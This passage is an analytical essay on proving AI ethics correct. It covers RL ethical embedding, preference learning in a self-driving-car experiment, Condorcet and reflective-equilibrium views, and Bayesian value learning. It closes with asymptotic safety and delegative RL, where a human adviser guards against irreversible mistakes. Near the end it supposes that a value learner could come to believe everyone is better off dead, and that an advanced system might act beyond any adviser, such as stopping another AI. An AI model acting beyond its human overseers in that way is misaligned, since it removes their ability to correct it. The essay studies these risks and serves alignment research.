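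But the theorem takes the reward as given. Q-learning converges to showing reply A if the rewards for the climber's replies follow the weights (3, 1), and to reply C if they follow (1, 2). It converges with probability 1 in both cases, so convergence is no reason to prefer either set of weights. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho recognise that the reward function is what most needs reflection, and they suggest that differences in it could explain moral disagreement between cultures. The ethic is therefore objective only relative to a reward.

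They propose survival as the reward, including the survival of humanity as a whole, because it fits an evolutionary account of morality. Even if evolution selected people for survival, this would not show that survival is all that matters. The choice also undermines the claim about learning, because the learning rates can satisfy the theorem's conditions only if the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A person who dies from an action cannot try it again, and humanity cannot learn from its own extinction.

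Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, are more cautious. They accept that anyone who proves an action moral can do so only relative to a particular ethical theory. They then ask how many examples of morally optimal behaviour a system needs, and cite a standard bound:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| − ln δ).

If a rule fits every one of a large enough set of random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ it will be wrong in at most a share ε of new cases. The number of examples needed depends on ε, δ and the size of H, the set of rules the system considers, which has to include the correct one. With two weights and 100 possible values for each, |H| is 10,000, so about 1,221 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The same number would be enough if the examples came from people with terrible morals, and the system would then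 copy their judgments accurately.

Since good examples are hard to obtain, Shaw and colleagues propose a network of learning systems that influence one another until they agree. If xᵢ is the current position of system i, it changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is how much system i trusts system j. Systems that communicate often enough converge to a common position. Three systems that trust each other equally, and start with weights of 1, 2 and 6 on harm avoided, all end at 3. If the right weight were 1, they would agree on a weight that is 2 too high. Their agreement is evidence that the averaging worked.

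Shaw and colleagues let trust vary because one position may suit no one in a divided society. Each system judges the others' actions by its own current principles. For example, a system might give another a 50% chance of being moral, and expect a moral agent to take a certain action 10% of the time and an immoral agent to take it 60% of the time. After seeing the action, its trust falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. A system therefore loses its neighbours' trust in the same way whether it discovers a better principle than theirs or a worse one.

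They argue in defence that morals emerge from societies, and that nobody should hold machines to a higher standard than people. If they are right, agreement could be a reason to think the weights are right, but only if it is agreement with the society. They therefore train the systems on human examples first and allow people to belong to the network.

### A large enough ethical weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, prove a theorem that looks more like a correctness guarantee. Their agent has a goal of its own, with reward R₀. It also receives a penalty R_N for breaking norms and a reward R_E for praiseworthy actions. A policy is *ethical* if it achieves the best possible total on both R_N and R_E, and *ethical-optimal* if it also does best on R₀ among the ethical policies. The theorem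 states that if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight w for which every policy that maximises

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal. Designers can then train the agent on this single reward, a step the paper calls ethical embedding.

The proof compares policies one at a time. Let π be an ethical-optimal policy and ρ an unethical one. Write V₀ for a policy's total on the agent's own goal and E for its total on the two ethical rewards. E(π) is larger than E(ρ), because π achieves the maximum on both ethical rewards and ρ misses at least one. So π beats ρ as soon as

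w > (V₀(ρ) − V₀(π)) / (E(π) − E(ρ)).

We need to consider only deterministic policies. There are finitely many of them, so the largest of these ratios is finite, and any weight above it works.

In the paper's example, rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it at another agent, which costs 10 on R_N, or push it into a bin, which earns 10 on R_E. The values below include discounting:

| Policy | Own goal V₀ | Ethical total E | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 |
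|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 3.67 | −0.33 | −5.33 |
| Obeys the norm but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.99 |

The ethical policy becomes the only optimal one when w exceeds (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7. If the designers multiplied the rewards for the agent's own goal by ten, w would have to exceed 7.

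The theorem shows how a weighted sum can imitate strict priority, even though weighted sums cannot express strict priority in general. With finitely many policies, there is a smallest amount by which an unethical policy falls short, so some finite weight is large enough to outweigh anything such a policy gains elsewhere. If the agent could break a norm by ever smaller amounts, there might be no such weight.

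The theorem is also a true optimisation guarantee, but it assumes the ethical rewards are correct. If the designers had mistakenly given the reward of 10 for hiding the rubbish under a bush, the theorem would guarantee a weight at which the agent hides it, and that policy would be ethical-optimal by the paper's definitions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge this. They separate the specification of rewards from the embedding and prove a result only about the embedding.

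The condition that an ethical policy exists has been compared to the principle that "ought implies can", but it is stronger than that suggests, because an ethical policy must reach the maximum on norms and on praiseworthy actions at the same time. If Dargasz's robot can rescue a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge, and the designers penalise pushing and reward rescue, no policy reaches both maxima. The theorem then does not apply, even though the relative weights matter in this kind of case.

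*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same result with a single ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the approach to several moral values. In their example, a self-driving car's behaviour depends on the order of priority among safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective). Someone has to choose that order before the guarantee can apply. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) argues that researchers should now accept that such techniques can produce much ethical behaviour and concentrate on how objectives and constraints can represent ethics.

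### An experiment with an outside standard

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) compares what software learned from people's feedback with a moral standard that did not come from that feedback. The software takes over a self-driving car when braking cannot prevent a crash, and can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The researchers used 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. A codebook listed the action that injures the fewest pedestrians as each scenario's "utilitarian" answer. That answer was to stay on course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40. Separately, two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics, compared pairs of driving decisions and picked the more ethically appropriate one. The training reward combined a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to their choices,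 weighted 0.7, with a basic safety reward, weighted 0.3.

After two million training steps, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A program that always swerved left would be correct in half of the 200 scenarios. When the researchers trained the software without raters, directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the software faithfully learned this "coherent but normatively incorrect objective". They report that the software chose self-sacrifice over the utilitarian answer in about half of the scenarios.

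The gap in accuracy is probably real, because the 95% interval for 17 correct answers out of 40 runs from about 27% to 58%, well below 90.3%. But 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage, so the two figures may come from different scenarios.

The evidence that the raters taught a coherent objective is weaker. The software never swerved left, but it did swerve right. Neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor a preference for inaction obviously explains this difference, so training may have failed to learn one of the three actions. One of the paper's captions attributes the result to overfitting to "human preference noise" rather than to a coherent objective. The paper does not report how often the two raters agreed or how well the fitted reward predicted comparisons not used to fit it, which would help decide between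 these explanations. The experiment therefore does not show whether the low score came from the raters' values, a poor feedback model or a failure of training.

### Did the raters or the standard err?

Even if the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, they answered the question the researchers asked, about which decision was more ethically appropriate. If designers want a car that injures as few pedestrians as possible, they should write that rule down instead of asking people what they find admirable. The success of direct training supports this advice, but it shows only that software can learn the standard when the reward reflects it.

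The codebook is not a neutral measure of whether the car does what is right. It also contains a "Kantian" standard, under which the car always stays on course. The two standards agree in only 60 of the 200 scenarios, so at least one is wrong in each of the other 140.

Both standards are also crude versions of the theories they represent. The utilitarian answer counts only pedestrians, so it favours swerving into a wall to save two of them even if that kills three passengers, whom a utilitarian would also count. Sacrificing passengers to save pedestrians would often be correct by this standard, so it's unclear why self-sacrifice should lower the score. The Kantian answer forbids swerving even onto an empty road, but a separate Kantian penalty in the paper applies only when a swerve hits someone.

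The raters' reluctance to steer a car into somebody may reflect a real moral difference, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Mbrice and colleagues attribute it instead to omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. They also cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people favoured utilitarian choices in the abstract but resisted them when they or their families were at risk. Judgements that change depending on who is in the car are poor evidence of what the car should do. These raters were not in the car, so they could endorse self-sacrifice without any risk to themselves.

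Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot settle the matter. A useful next step would be to show raters the casualty counts and the arguments on both sides, then ask again. If they kept their preference, it would be harder to dismiss as a mistake. But that inference assumes one of several views about what makes a moral judgement right.

### What would make weights right

Some people hold that the right weights do not depend on what anyone says or would say. This view explains how a whole society can be wrong, as societies that accepted slavery were. On this view, feedback is only evidence of the right weights, and we can prove something about rightness if we assume that the evidence is reliable. The best-known example is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each evaluator has a 60% chance of being right about a choice between two options, and their errors are independent, the majority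 of 101 evaluators is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

No theorem guarantees the 60% figure. Measuring how reliable evaluators are requires cases with known answers, and these tend to be easy cases where nearly everybody agrees. Evaluators who do well on them may still share a bias about risky sports. It is also doubtful that evaluators err independently, because people from the same culture often make the same mistakes.

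A different view is that the right weights are the ones people would endorse after informed reflection. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for a state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together. On this view, the evaluator with weights (3, 1) could be wrong by her own standards, because she might move to (1, 2) after talking to climbers about why they accept the risk.

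One could prove a theorem about reflection by modelling each round as a rule that turns old weights into new ones. If every round brings any two people's weights closer by at least a fixed factor, everyone's weights approach a single end point, for the same reason that retraining converges when influence is weak. For example, if each round halves the distance to a weight of 2, people who start at 5 and 1 will be at about 2.003 and 1.999 after ten rounds. But reflection might reinforce people's existing leanings, moving everyone above 2 towards 3 and everyone below 2 towards 1. Then there are two end points, and which one is right for a person depends on where they started.

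Psychologists could test which pattern real people follow. They would still have to decide which facts and arguments participants hear and for how long, and those choices could affect the views participants end up with. If the system supplies the arguments, it may produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify its weights.

Many political philosophers judge shared decisions by the procedure that produced them. On this view, weights are right if they result from a fair process, much as the result of a fair election is legitimate whoever wins. Mathematicians can contribute most here, because they can state many fairness conditions as axioms and prove that a method satisfies them. If the view is correct and the axioms capture fairness, such a proof comes close to guaranteeing that the weights are right. But designers would have to choose the procedure deliberately. A Bradley–Terry fit to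 pooled comparisons of separate options amounts to a Borda count, whether or not anyone decided that a Borda count was the fair rule.

Fair procedures can also give different results. Suppose three evaluators all give autonomy a weight of 1, and give harm avoided weights of 1, 1 and 7. The average harm-avoided weight is 3, which selects climbing reply A. The median is 1, which selects reply B. Both rules treat the evaluators equally, so equal treatment alone is not a reason to prefer one. It is also unclear whether the evaluators should have a vote, since the climber is the one at risk.

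The main objection is that a fair vote can have a terrible result, such as giving no weight to harm to an unpopular minority. Defenders can answer by requiring every outcome to respect certain rights. But then the procedure does not determine everything, and the rights need their own justification.

### The basin of attraction

Some alignment researchers argue that a system does not need the right weights at the start if it aims to act on people's true values and represents its uncertainty about what those are, because it will then look for evidence and improve. All sufficiently good starting points would lead to the same result. Such a set of starting points is called a basin of attraction.

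The argument usually treats the system as a Bayesian learner, and the mathematics supports part of it. Even a very bad starting belief does little lasting harm. Suppose the only candidate weights are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the learner starts by giving (1, 2) a probability of one in a million. Someone whose weights are (1, 2) then repeatedly compares climbing replies A and C. That person chooses C 73% of the time, while someone with weights (3, 1) would choose it 27% of the time. Each choice of C therefore multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 2) by about 2.7, and each choice of A divides them by the same amount. Typically, the odds will be about even after 30 answers and about a million to one in favour of (1, 2) after 60.

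Learning the right weights requires several assumptions. The learner must give those weights some positive probability at the start, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. People's answers must distinguish the right weights from the alternatives. The learner's model of how those answers relate to people's true values must also be correct, which is the hardest of these assumptions to secure.

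Suppose the evaluator answers with weights (3, 1), and the learner considers two explanations. Either (3, 1) are the right weights and the evaluator reports them accurately, or (1, 2) are the right weights and the evaluator is too protective. Any given answer has the same probability under both explanations, so a learner that starts out 90% confident in the first will still be 90% confident after a million answers. It does not converge on the right weights in this case, even though the basin is wide.

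Defenders can reply that a system built on a language model has more evidence than comparisons alone. Its training text includes moral arguments, criticism of common biases and accounts by people who regretted being too cautious. This material is useful because it could favour one explanation over the other. But the learner still needs an assumption about how strongly an argument or a regret supports particular weights. If that assumption is mistaken, more of the same evidence may only make the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

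The reasoning behind the tracking bound also applies to self-correction. Suppose each round multiplies the error in the weights by ρ, and mistakes about the evidence then add b. If ρ is below 1, the error settles at a level proportional to b, so it disappears only if b is zero. If ρ is above 1, the error grows, which can happen when a system with worse values also makes worse corrections. The claim that a roughly aligned learner corrects itself therefore assumes that ρ is below 1 and b is small. These are empirical assumptions about a particular system and the people who correct it, so a general theorem about Bayesian learning does not establish them.

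### Safe only in the limit

A learner that would eventually reach the right weights could still do great damage on the way. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post on an internet forum, illustrates this with an extreme example. It assumes an agent that correctly understands what counts as evidence of the values humanity would endorse on reflection. Such an agent can presumably learn almost any values, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny but positive chance that they will produce that sequence. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1. It may still be asymptotically safe, meaning safe in the long run, because a competent learner can allow for a low, steady rate of flipped bits.

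The post accepts the risk from cosmic rays, rightly, since almost nothing is safe with probability 1. A commenter points out that guarantees stronger than asymptotic safety may be available. For example, a theorem might show that by a stated time the agent is within ε of the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

The more practical problem is that some mistakes are irreversible. If the chance of a catastrophic mistake at step t is 0.01/t², the total risk over an unlimited future is about 1.6%. If the chance is 0.01/t, it still falls to zero, but if the mistakes are independent, the total risk reaches about 13% over the first million steps and approaches certainty in the long run. So proving that the error rate goes to zero isn't enough when a single error can be irreversible. The rate also has to fall fast enough and be low at the beginning, when the system has learned the least.

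Another reader describes delegative reinforcement learning, which is meant to address this. At each step, the agent acts if it is confident that an action is safe, and otherwise lets a human adviser act for it. It can generalise from what it has seen, so it doesn't need to watch the adviser in every situation. The agent provably comes close to the best achievable long-run reward as it gives more weight to the distant future, and it avoids irreversible mistakes while it learns.

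The proof assumes the adviser never takes an irreversibly bad action and has at least a small chance of taking the best one. This assumption is much weaker than assuming the adviser's weights are right, since a person can avoid disasters without knowing the exact trade-off between harm and autonomy. But the adviser must still be right about which actions are disastrous. A later version allows a small chance that following the adviser leads to disaster, partly because an advanced system might have to do things no adviser could do alone, such as stopping another AI that is dangerous.
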